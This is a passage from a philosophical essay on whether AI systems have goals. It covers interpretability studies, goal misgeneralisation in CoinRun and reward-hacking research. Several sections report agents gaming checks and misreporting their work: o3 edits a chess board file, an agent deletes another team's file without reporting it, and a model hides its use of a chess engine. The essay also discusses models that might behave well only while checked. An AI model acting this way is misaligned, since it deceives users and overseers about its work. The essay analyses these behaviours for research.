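Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may deal with another of their examples, a stone that supposedly craves cheese but cannot move. For the empty maze, they answer that zero is also the highest score available, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true but harmless, since none of the behaviours provides evidence of a goal. The proof also covers their example of a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it turns. They doubt this because one could model the mouse's choice as affecting where it goes, but the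 score is still zero if both choices have the same utility.

Their example does show a real limitation, because a hungry mouse searching an empty maze probably wants cheese but scores zero for getting it. That score is acceptable if it measures evidence from one situation, as MacDermott and colleagues say, but misleading if read as the strength of the mouse's desire. An agent may also have a goal that it lacks the ability to reach. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that allows for this by first testing what an agent can do and then comparing its performance with the best it could achieve with those abilities.

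### Which cheese, and which mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard's next objection is that one can add a further condition to any goal and ask whether the agent has the more specific goal instead. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, and it may want to eat the cheese now or only to secure it for later. Similarly, a tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. The result about utilities that a system can't affect does not help with this objection.

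Experiments can answer some of these questions. If researchers replace the cheddar with mozzarella and the mouse loses interest, its goal was not just cheese. But researchers can always add more conditions, and the mouse may have no settled response to some of them. In those cases, there seems to be no fact about exactly what the mouse wants. Dennett says the same about people whose beliefs are confused, and adds that it can be an objective fact that such a question has no answer.

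Agents that respond to one another raise a more technical problem for the measure. For example, two mice might each decide where to go by observing what the other decides. In a causal diagram, the arrows between their decisions would form a loop, but the measure requires a diagram without loops. One can often remove the loop by having each mouse respond to the other's previous move. However, the value of a move will still depend on the other mouse's strategy. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

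This is a serious practical difficulty, because many AI agents will work with people and other agents. But it mostly shows that the score is hard to calculate. A researcher can also fix the second mouse's strategy and treat it as part of the first mouse's surroundings, though the result then holds only for that opponent.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system, and not a property of the system itself. They are right that it describes fit, but a measurement made relative to a model can still state a fact about the system. A car's speed is relative to the road or to another car, and there is a fact about how fast the car is moving relative to each. Similarly, once someone has specified the situation, the options and the utility function, the mouse's score does not depend on anyone's opinion. The measurer's choices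 affect the result more when a score combines several qualities for a practical purpose. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026), for example, proposes averaging marks from 0 to 4 for purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, to help decide how closely people should supervise a system. Chiappetta and Mahari have not yet tested the proposal, and they weight the five qualities equally as a decision about supervision, not as a finding about agents.

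Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to put agents in realistic simulations and watch for features such as persistence, without first defining the agents' goals. This may well be a good way to find dangerous behaviour. But saying that an agent persists requires saying what it persists in, so the problem of specifying goals is likely to return.

### Goals as internal states

Realists like Fodor think that a goal description's success at predicting behaviour is only evidence of something inside the system. On their view, a goal is an internal state that represents an outcome and guides the system towards it. Because this present state causes the behaviour, the view avoids backward causation.

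Dennett accepts that such patterns have causal powers. He notes that a restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch" will attract more people in New York than in Tokyo, and that what people take it to mean predicts this better than the colour of its letters. He also expects complicated agents to contain internal representations. But he thinks it is beyond doubt that goals predict behaviour, and treats the existence of a matching set of structures in the brain as a separate claim that is plausible but unproven.

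Studying a system's behaviour and studying its internals can support each other. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, suggests that if a system adapts its behaviour robustly across many kinds of environment, it has probably acquired a rich causal model of the world, which makes it more plausible that it has goals. Interpretability research can check this inference from behaviour to internal states.

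Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that examining a system's internals will help identify its goals, because different systems could pursue the same goal through quite different internal mechanisms. A mouse that has learned to find cheese may represent only something yellow, in which case part of what makes cheese its goal lies outside its head. They also trained up to 1,000 very simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and found that a classifier given a network's weights could not identify which task it had learned. This experiment is weak evidence about goals, because sorting points into two groups is hardly a goal, and researchers who look for representations usually examine a network's activations while it works. They also cite a more interesting study of real mice, whose brains represented how far they had progressed through a task. Such a signal could guide an animal that doesn't represent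 the goal itself.

### A language model in a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for both behavioural and representational evidence of goals in one system. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, a text description of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. About 97% of the model's moves lay on a shortest route in the smallest grids (7 by 7 squares), and about 79% did in the largest (15 by 15). Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

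When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another test, where one of two equally short routes had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of trials. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A description that gives the model a second, weaker goal of collecting keys is longer than one that treats these detours as noise in its pursuit of the goal square, but it predicts the model's behaviour better.

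Researchers trained probes to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations just before it began to reason, to find out what the model represented. The better probe was right about roughly 70% of squares. It usually found the goal but often marked neighbouring squares as the goal too, so the model seemed to represent locations only approximately. A simpler probe did much worse.

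An agent that acts sensibly could look aimless if its map is inaccurate. If the model places the goal one square too far to the left, a move to the left may be wrong in the real grid but right on the model's map. Arghal and colleagues found that, on average, 58% of the wrong moves were right on the map they had decoded. This is suggestive, but there are only four possible moves and often two of them are good, so many wrong moves would be right on an inaccurate map by chance. Over all moves, the real grid predicted the model's choices slightly better than the decoded map did (about 87% versus 82.5%).

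A probe also decoded the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before reasoning, the probe got all of the next five moves right in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would do so in about 0.1%, but that baseline is easy to beat because moves across a grid tend to repeat.

None of this establishes that the map or the plan drives the model's behaviour. The researchers replaced activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the agent was elsewhere. Replacing a single layer at the positions they had probed did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced every layer at once, and only at the description of the grid or just before the answer. Replacing every layer at the description is close to showing the model a different grid, so it reveals little about where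 a goal might be inside the model. The study gives good evidence that the model represents where the goal square is and something about its next moves, but leaves open whether it has the kind of internal state that realists call a goal.

### Planning a rhyme

The best evidence for such a state comes from poetry. The study by Lindsey and colleagues that traced the route from Dallas to Austin also examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In an example from Anthropic's summary of the work, the first line ends with "grab it" and the model continues, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, so the model had not waited until it had written most of the second line to look for a rhyme.

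Lindsey and colleagues then changed those features. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that led up to "green", even though this didn't rhyme. The model's state at the line break represents a later word and affects the words that lead to it, which is very close to what a realist means by a goal, though this one lasts for only one line.

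Not all models work this way. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) notes that even the original study found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems. That paper tested small open models on 8,640 lines of verse and found no plan for the rhyme at the line break. Its interventions strongly affected the next word, but the effect was gone six words later. These models seem to select the rhyme only when they reach it. *What's the plan?* (2026), by contrast, reports planning circuits like Claude's in other language models.

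In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui distinguish between a probe finding information about the coming rhyme in a model's activations and the model using that information. They studied three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, with prompts such as a line ending in "fright". In all three, a probe could predict the rhyme from the activations at the end of the first line, and did so better in larger models. To test whether a model used the information, Ma and Rui replaced its activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the end of the first line.

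Even a rhyme that the model uses may not shape the rest of the line. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) strengthened the features for a different rhyme in Qwen-3 models. The larger models, with 8 to 14 billion weights, switched to the new rhyme. They had some representation of this goal, but the words they wrote before it did not generally prepare for it any better. A person who has decided to end a line with "night" would usually steer the sentence towards something that happens at night.

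### Whether looking inside can settle the question

Internal evidence can settle some questions that ordinary behaviour leaves open. A finished couplet may look the same whether the writer planned the rhyme or improvised it, but the experiments on Claude distinguish the two. The researchers changed the internal states as well as reading them, which matters because a probe can detect information that a model never uses.

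Identifying a goal from an internal state, including how specific the goal is, still requires considering what the state does and what it is connected to. A feature that researchers label "rabbit" might represent the animal, the word or a sound that suits the rhyme. To decide between these, they look at the texts that activate the feature and at what it makes the model write. Dennett makes a similar point about a thermostat, whose internal state concerns the temperature of a room only because it is connected to a thermometer and a boiler. The same device could control the water in a tank if it were connected differently.

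Internal evidence is most valuable when people have not seen how a system behaves in the situations that matter. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with goals its developers don't want might still behave well when doing so serves those goals. The descriptions "it tries to help" and "it tries to help while someone is checking" could then both fit every test result. Dennett's account still distinguishes them, because they predict different behaviour when nobody is checking, and at most one of those predictions is right. If researchers found an internal state that represented whether anyone was checking, and showed that changing it changed what the system did, they would have a reason to prefer the second description before the system had caused any harm.

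Realists and Dennett disagree only about systems that would behave alike in every possible situation but differ inside. Dennett would ascribe the same goals to two such systems. A realist could say that only one has a goal, if only one contains a state that represents the outcome. Further training might still make the systems behave differently, because the same training could affect two different mechanisms differently. Someone who wants to predict what a system will do after further training therefore has a reason to look inside it, even if its present behaviour is already predictable.

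## Cases where training, intended use and behaviour point to different purposes

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained several real agents much like the one that heads for the place where a coin used to be. The agents' training, their makers' wishes and their behaviour are all on record, so when the accounts of purpose disagree about them, it is seldom because we don't know what happened.

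### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which ends the game. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

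Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but uses them to pursue something other than what earned the reward. An agent that got stuck at the first unfamiliar obstacle would instead have failed by losing its skills.

Counting coins is a poor test of what the agent is pursuing, because a character running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that ignored the screen and cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. Its behaviour after missing a coin is better evidence. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin visible behind it.

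Langosco and colleagues found that the agent missed the coin much less often when one training level in fifty had a randomly placed coin, and that more variety helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agent then went to coins wherever they were placed. More variation was needed in mazes, where Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region in the top right corner. The agent kept using location as a guide unless that region was quite large.

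### What the CoinRun agent was after

Moving the coin rules out "reach the coin" as the agent's goal, but the agent might still have been going either right or to the wall where the coin had always been. To tell which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time. On the behavioural account, its goal was therefore to get as far right as possible. The goal is the same on the predictive account, because that description best predicts the agent's next move.

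An experimenter could distinguish the goal "reach the coin" from "go right" more cleanly by starting the agent in the middle of a level with the coin to its left, so that it couldn't hit the coin by accident while running right. The experimenter would first have to check that the agent can move left when it needs to. Otherwise, running away from the coin might show a lack of skill rather than a different goal.

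An agent with the wrong goal also differs from one with no goal. Langosco and colleagues showed this by applying Orseau's method for distinguishing agents from mere devices to paths they wrote themselves on a 20-by-20 grid. One path took the shortest route to where the goal had been in training, ignoring the goal's new location. The method gave this path a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent. For a path that wandered at random unless it came across a memorised route, the probability was about 7%. They could not do the same for CoinRun, because the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

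On the etiological account, running right is for reaching coins. The agent earned points only for coins, not for reaching the right-hand end of the level, so training strengthened running right because it led to coins. When the agent runs past a coin, running right fails to serve its function because the surroundings no longer match the ones that established the behaviour, not because anything in the agent has broken. The same is true of a toad that snaps at a pellet someone has flicked past it.

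Running right can have the function of reaching coins while the agent's goal is the right-hand end, because a behaviour's goal and function can differ, as with Wright's plankton. Butlin's account, which ties an agent's goals to the feedback it learned from, seems to imply instead that the coin was the goal all along. But then the agent trained only on fixed coins has the same goal as the one trained with a few random ones, though the first ignores coins and the second goes after them. Langosco and colleagues' comparison with evolution suggests why this is wrong. People want food and love because such wants helped their ancestors leave descendants, yet nobody thinks that someone eating cake is trying to have grandchildren. The history gives the appetite a function, but it doesn't replace the person's goal with that function.

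In another game, an agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying. Keys had been a means of opening chests in training, but the agent now pursued them even when they opened nothing.

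The agent's purpose in deployment depends on whom one asks. Langosco and colleagues call reaching the coin the "intended objective", and a games company would presumably mean the same. But they trained this agent to find out whether it would ignore a moved coin, so it served their purpose by missing the coin. In another maze, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. They count this as misgeneralisation *if* the agent is meant to collect lines and not gems, and nothing in the network could establish which it is meant to collect.

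A causal-role analysis ascribes no goal to the agent, but it helps explain why the agent's moves did not always match the reward estimates made within its network. The network had an "actor", which chose the moves, and a "critic", which estimated future reward to guide the actor's training. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. When the wall was permeable, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached it, yet the agent carried on through. Someone looking inside the network for a state that represents the agent's goal could easily pick the critic's high estimate near the wall and predict that the agent would stop there. That prediction would be wrong because the critic's function was to guide the actor's training, not to choose the moves.

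### Passing the check without doing the task

The CoinRun agent scores badly on the reward used to train it. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from failures caused by a badly specified reward, where unwanted behaviour scores well. Many current AI agents seem to fail in the second way. They pass the check on a task without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking or cheating.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate among the 20 models was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance, but small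 differences mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, for example, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Faisal reports that Gray Swan's test counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should not cross. In one scenario, someone asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

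*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead defines cheating as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts an agent as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Deleting the file plainly violated the intent of the request, but whether it broke an explicit rule depends on the instructions. All of these definitions compare the agent's conduct with something people wanted or specified. Calling a run a cheat therefore applies the standard of deployment functions. A cheating rate measures how often an agent falls short of that standard, but it does not explain why the agent does so.

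### Malfunction or success

The research group Palisade told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat fairly. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board, and never won without cheating. Philip Ward (2026) writes in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that "nothing malfunctioned", because the models pursued their assigned objective in a way that nobody had meant to allow.

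Ward is right that nothing in the model had broken, but a coding agent that makes a failing test disappear without fixing the fault has still failed at its deployment function. The chess case is less clear, because a test of whether models cheat doesn't require them to play fairly.

The developer's training may support the opposite verdict. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* points out that cheats that arise in training are by definition positively reinforced. If an agent learned to skip difficult tests because skipping them earned reward, then skipping them counts as success on the etiological account. This verdict and the customer's complaint can both be correct.

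A given model may or may not have such a history. NIST, the American standards agency, says only that models may have had chances to learn these strategies in training. If an agent meets a loophole unlike anything in its training, the verdict depends on which habit the training established. A habit of doing whatever passes would cover the new loophole, but a habit of skipping difficult tests would not. This is the same problem as the toad's, but here it has practical consequences, because a developer who removes one loophole has fixed the habit of skipping difficult tests but not the habit of doing whatever passes.

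### Whether cheating is a goal of the agent's own

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that models showed awareness that their cheating was not what users wanted, and disavowed it when asked, so some cheating is not a simple misunderstanding. METR reasonably concluded that the models seemed misaligned with their users' goals, but this does not identify what the models were pursuing instead.

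Changing a model's instructions can help to show what purpose its behaviour serves. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated a chess test in which the prompt told OpenAI's Astra that it was being evaluated on "your ability" and that only a win would score. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 attempts, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed this in its final answers. Hoang thought that a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability. When the prompt said "your own reasoning" instead, without prohibiting the engine, Astra used the engine in only one of ten games and lost the other nine.

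This is strong evidence against "win at any cost", since a loss still scored nothing and the engine was still there. But Hoang found the wording by trying 41 variations, so most rewordings might not work as well. Astra's silence about the engine is also a reason not to excuse it entirely. The commenter Brendan Long replied that an AI system is still dangerous if people have to find the exact words that make it do what they meant. He is right about safety, but his claim is compatible with Hoang's point that misreading an unstated rule differs from knowingly breaking one.

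Other agents' behaviour also has a large effect on what an agent does. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and had no teammates' work to look at, 33% cheated. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. This difference comes from what the agents had just read, not from their training. Both results fit the goal of getting work accepted, but most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. No single simple goal predicts all of these results, and part of the behaviour looks more like imitation.

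The closest modern equivalent of moving the coin is to change what a model believes will earn reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, did this with two copies of the same model. They trained each copy on invented articles and textbooks about the preferences of its grader, the program that scores its work, and of a rival authority such as the user or OpenAI's leadership. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain way of writing a loop in a program and the other authority prefers the alternative. The other copy's documents reverse the two. The measure is

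grader gap = (how often the first copy uses the style) − (how often the second copy does)

If the first copy used the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap. The opposed preferences matter because, without them, a model that had only learned that a style was popular, or assumed that users wanted it too, could look as if it were trying to please its grader.

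Højmark and colleagues tested versions of o3 saved at different points in reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed small. The late version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a forbidden tool, but could then finish the task only by using it. A model that keeps its promise because honesty earns reward behaves just like an honest model until its beliefs about the grader change.

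To check the measure, they applied it to a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat. Its gap on one style was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. But a second cheating model changed far less. Højmark and colleagues stress that cheating and reward-seeking do not imply each other. An agent may skip difficult tests out of a narrow habit, without representing a grader, and one that seeks reward may behave well because good behaviour is rewarded. Their definition also leaves open whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

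Some models therefore seem to have acquired the grader's approval as a goal, in the sense that it directs their behaviour even against the known wishes of users and developers. A cheating rate alone can't show that a particular agent has this goal. None of these experiments bears on whether approval matters to the model the way a drink matters to a thirsty person.

### The verdicts compared

The table applies five accounts to four systems. The image classifier is a network like AlexNet, and the cheating agent is a coding agent that makes its tests pass without fixing the program.

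| Account | Thermostat | Image classifier | CoinRun agent | Cheating agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Goal: the set temperature | No goal, since it has nothing to correct | Goal: as far right as possible | Goal: passing the tests, if it finds another way when one is blocked |
| Causal-role | No goal; the metal strip registers temperature | No goal; parts help to label pictures | No goal; parts help it to run right | No goal; parts help it to pass the tests |
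| Etiological | No goal, since it learned nothing; parts have functions from their makers' choices | No goal; parts have functions from training | Running right is for reaching coins | Success at a trained function, if training rewarded such cheats |
| Deployment | For keeping people comfortable | For labelling pictures correctly | For reaching coins, or for showing that it ignores them | For fixing the program, so cheating is a failure |
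| Predictive | A goal in name only, since a simple rule predicts as well | The same as for the thermostat | Goal: as far right as possible | Depends on what it does when instructions or beliefs about the grader change |

In the first two columns, people agree on the facts but use the word "goal" for different things. They can agree on how a thermostat works, why someone bought it and what it does when a window opens, yet disagree about whether it has a goal. No experiment would settle that disagreement. The CoinRun agent once raised a factual question, because "reach the coin" and "go right" predicted different behaviour and nobody had tested them. Tests with a moved coin and a permeable wall answered it. Anyone who still insists that the agent's real goal is the coin is using "goal" to mean what the training rewarded.

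The cheating agent is different because much of the disagreement about it is factual. Developers can check their records to see whether training rewarded similar cheats. Researchers can reword the instructions, or change what the model believes about its grader, and see whether the cheating stops. Whether to call the result a malfunction is then mostly a choice of standard, and a customer asking for a refund has good reason to judge the agent by what it was deployed to do. But whether the agent wants to pass the tests or just has a habit of skipping difficult ones is a factual question. If the developer makes it impossible to skip tests, only an agent that wants to pass will look for another way to cheat.

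## What goals and functions explain that a mechanism does not

Suppose researchers establish that a coding agent really wants its tests to pass. A sceptic could accept this and still think the goal explains nothing, because the agent's weights, its input and any random numbers the program draws already determine every word it writes.

### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed this objection in detail for human minds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* sets it out as four claims that are plausible one at a time but seem inconsistent together. Applied to a network that turns left in a maze to get a coin, they are:

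1. The network's goal is a cause of the left turn.
2. The turn has a sufficient physical cause, which is the state of the chips that hold the weights and the picture of the maze.
3. The goal is distinct from that physical cause, since a network with quite different weights could have the same goal.
4. An event with a sufficient cause has no other cause at the same time, unless two independent processes bring it about, as when lightning strikes a house just as a dropped match sets fire to it.

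The weights determine the network's goal, so the goal and the weights are not independent. The exception for the burning house therefore doesn't apply, and claims 2, 3 and 4 imply that claim 1 is false.

Kim held a similar principle about explanation, that an event cannot have two complete and independent explanations. Moore (2016), in *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation*, traces both principles to Ockham's razor, the rule against assuming more than is necessary. Kim argued that if an event in the nervous system is enough to make someone climb, the person would have climbed whatever they believed or wanted, so their beliefs and desires are irrelevant. Kim at first allowed mental causes that depend on physical ones, but later called this "a gimmick with no meaning". Moore thinks the principle about explanation should become stricter in the same way. On this view, once we can explain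 sleep completely by what it does to connections in the brain, we no longer need to mention tiredness.

The argument is a much bigger problem for goals than for functions. A part's causal-role function belongs to the mechanism, so it is not a separate cause that could compete with it. Etiological functions and designers' purposes concern earlier causes. Training explains why the weights are as they are, and the weights explain the turn. Kim's principle allows such chains because it excludes only a second cause acting at the same time.

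Kim's argument also seems to prove too much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same reasoning may apply to biology, geology and economics, and it also applies to weights. A chip contains electric charges, which engineers interpret as numbers, and the same weights can run on different kinds of chip. By Kim's reasoning, the charges would cause everything the chip does and the weights would cause nothing. A sceptic could reply that, on any particular chip, the weights just are the charges. But then the goal might just be a state of the network in the same way, which amounts to rejecting claim 3.

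If so, the goal can be a cause, but mentioning it may still add nothing to an explanation that already cites the weights.

### Six hundred positions

A goal might make an explanation more general. In an open grid of 5 by 5 squares, an agent can be on any of 25 squares and a coin on any of the other 24, so there are 600 possible pairs of positions. We could describe the agent's behaviour with a table of 600 entries or with the single rule that it always moves nearer to the coin. If there can also be walls between neighbouring squares, there are 40 places to put one and about 1.1 trillion possible layouts (2 to the power of 40). No table could list them all in practice, but "it takes a shortest route to the coin" covers every layout in which the agent can reach the coin.

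The goal doesn't always determine which move the agent will make. When the agent and the coin are in the same row or column of the open grid, as in 200 of the 600 pairs, only one move takes the agent nearer, but in the other 400 pairs two moves do. If the coin was above the agent and to its left, the goal can explain why the agent went left rather than right, but explaining why it went left rather than up requires looking at the network.

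However, an explanation can be general without citing a goal. Suppose an agent steps towards the coin's column if it is in a different column, and otherwise steps towards the coin's row. This rule is about as short as the goal and determines all 600 moves. But if someone adds a wall, an agent following the rule may push against it for ever, whereas one that seeks the coin will go round it. A goal is worth mentioning when it correctly predicts behaviour that equally simple rules get wrong.

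Explaining a whole system's behavior by a goal has this advantage as long as the goal is a useful description of that behavior. How the agent came to behave this way doesn't matter, nor does whether reaching the coin is good for it. Functions of parts can also be general, since differently built networks may each contain something that tracks the coin.

### The peg and the board

The philosopher Hilary Putnam thought that general explanations are objectively better than detailed ones, and used the example of a peg and a wooden board to show why. *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober, 1999) describes a version in which the board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on each side. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch on each side goes through the square hole but not the round one, because each face of the peg measures about 1.33 inches from corner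 to corner.

In principle, one could deduce this from a description of every particle in the peg and the board. In *Putnam on reductionism*, Lugg quotes Putnam's remark that such a description doesn't necessarily explain what can be deduced from it, though Lugg disputes some of Putnam's arguments. Putnam holds that the shapes and sizes explain what happens and that the particles are irrelevant, since other particles arranged in the same shapes would have given the same result.

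Sober replies that explaining too much is different from not explaining at all. The peg's particles are relevant, unlike its colour, even if few people are interested in them. If smoking causes cancer, it does so through particular ingredients of the smoke. Chemists who discovered that different cigarettes contain different carcinogens would still be explaining why smokers get cancer. Putnam valued general explanations because they reveal laws, but Sober points out that there may also be laws about the particles.

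Sober is right that the details explain. Interpretability research would have little point if they didn't. But his argument doesn't show that the explanation by shape is redundant, which is what Kim needs.

### Which cause makes the difference

Some philosophers answer Kim by treating causes as difference-makers. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives two conditions for a mental state to be the difference-making cause of an action:

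1. If the person did not have that state, they would not perform the action.
2. If the person had that state in other similar circumstances, they would also perform it.

List applies the same idea to the goals of AI systems. Suppose the coin is directly to the left of the maze agent, and the agent moves left. Rounding its weights slightly would probably not change this move, so its exact weights fail the first condition. Its goal may meet both conditions, since the agent would have gone right if it had been seeking something on the right, and it will also go left in slightly different mazes as long as it seeks the coin.

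List and Menzies (2008) conclude in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* that whether a lower-level cause excludes a higher-level one depends on the case. For example, when moving left and moving up both take the agent nearer to the coin, a tiny change to the weights might alter its choice without altering its goal. In that case, the goal doesn't make the difference between moving left and moving up.

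A sensible way to test these conditions is to compare changes to a network that alter its goal with changes that do not. The philosopher James Woodward describes the result as conditional irrelevance. Psychologists can ignore many details of the brain when they use a psychological generalisation, even though the generalisation would be false if brains were built very differently. Imagining a different goal with exactly the same weights and activations would not test the conditions, because the weights and activations determine the goal. Sober raises this problem for the peg, since it is hard to know what would happen if the peg were a different size but all its particles were the same. Kim's claim that people would have climbed whatever they wanted faces a similar problem if what people want depends on the state of their brains.

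The reply to Kim works only if there is something that researchers can change. They can often change a coding agent's goal by changing its instructions. When they altered features for a planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model wrote a different line. But if "its goal is the coin" only means that an agent goes to coins, the goal cannot be what makes the agent go to them. To make a difference, a goal has to be a real state or setting that directs the behaviour, not just a useful description, though achieving it need not matter to the system. The functions of parts meet this requirement more easily, because researchers usually identify them by changing the parts.

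Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed a more modest defence, called program explanation. In one of their examples, a closed flask cracks because the water inside it is boiling. Particular molecules break the glass, but the temperature makes it almost certain that some molecules will hit the glass hard enough to break it. Similarly, an agent's goal might ensure that one of many possible patterns of activations will make it move left. The goal then explains the move even if only the pattern causes it, because it shows that the move did not depend on which of those patterns occurred.

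Bliss and Fernandez argue in *Program explanation and higher-order properties* that this defence works for higher-level properties but not for higher-order ones. Philosophers usually take a higher-level property to be one that belongs to a whole, as temperature belongs to the water, and a higher-order property to be the property of having some other property that plays a certain role. If having a goal means having some state or other that steers a system towards an outcome, then having a goal is a higher-order property and the objection applies to it.

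### Levels of description

List's paper is mainly about free will, but much of it concerns whether explanations by goals can be true of a computer. One can describe a computer as electricity flowing through microchips, as a series of operations on ones and zeros, or as software. List holds that a correct description at the lowest level doesn't make the others incorrect. People are also physical systems, and we still explain their votes by what they want.

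Like Dennett's realist critics, List treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence of agency, not as its definition. Physicists have good reason to believe in gravity because it explains so much, and List thinks we can have the same kind of reason to believe in agency.

Whether an agent could have acted otherwise also depends on the level of description. A deterministic network can make only one move if we fix every weight and activation, but if we fix only its goal and the positions in the open grid, two moves are possible in 400 of the 600 cases. List argues that choice requires alternatives at the level of goals, and that determinism at lower levels is irrelevant. This is a weak basis for free will, since the alternatives may appear only because the description leaves out what determines the move. But one can reject List's view of free will and still accept that goals explain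 an agent's behavior.

List considers the objection that a simple chess computer would also qualify as an agent. The computer compares the permitted moves and makes the one that scores best, which looks like choosing. List thinks we can explain it equally well as a device that maps each board position to a single next position, and that a mechanical description of a thermostat is similarly adequate. We should therefore attribute free will to a system only if explaining it as a choosing agent is clearly better than explaining it as a mechanism.

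The chess computer seems a better candidate for having a goal than this suggests. List concedes in a footnote that if stating the map requires mentioning the score the computer maximises, the description may still include choice. Without the score, the map would need a separate entry for every position, and chess has vastly more positions than the 600 in the grid.

List suggests that an AI system might qualify as an agent if it were so complex that explaining it without goals was practically impossible. This brings back the problem of Nozick's Martians, since better interpretability tools could remove the reason for calling a system an agent without changing the system. List can reply that the difficulty was only evidence of agency, and that a goal is a representation of a state to achieve. But then we need to know whether the system contains such a representation, and we can't establish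 that by showing that the system is easier to explain with goals.

### Predicting what nobody has tried

People who know a network's goal can roughly predict its behaviour in new situations from a rough description of them. Running the network gives more precise predictions, but it requires the weights and the exact input. A company's customers seldom have the weights of its networks, and nobody has the exact text of next month's conversations.

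A goal explanation also makes predictions that go beyond the evidence. An agent trained with the coin always in the top right corner encounters only 24 of the 600 pairs. "It wants the coin" and "it wants the corner" both predict what the agent will do in the other 576, whereas a table of what it did in training does not.

Attributing a goal to an agent can yield correct predictions even if the goal is only a useful description, but internal evidence of the goal gives people more reason to rely on an untested prediction. Knowing a part's function helps people predict what will happen if the part fails or an engineer removes it.

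### Standards and searches

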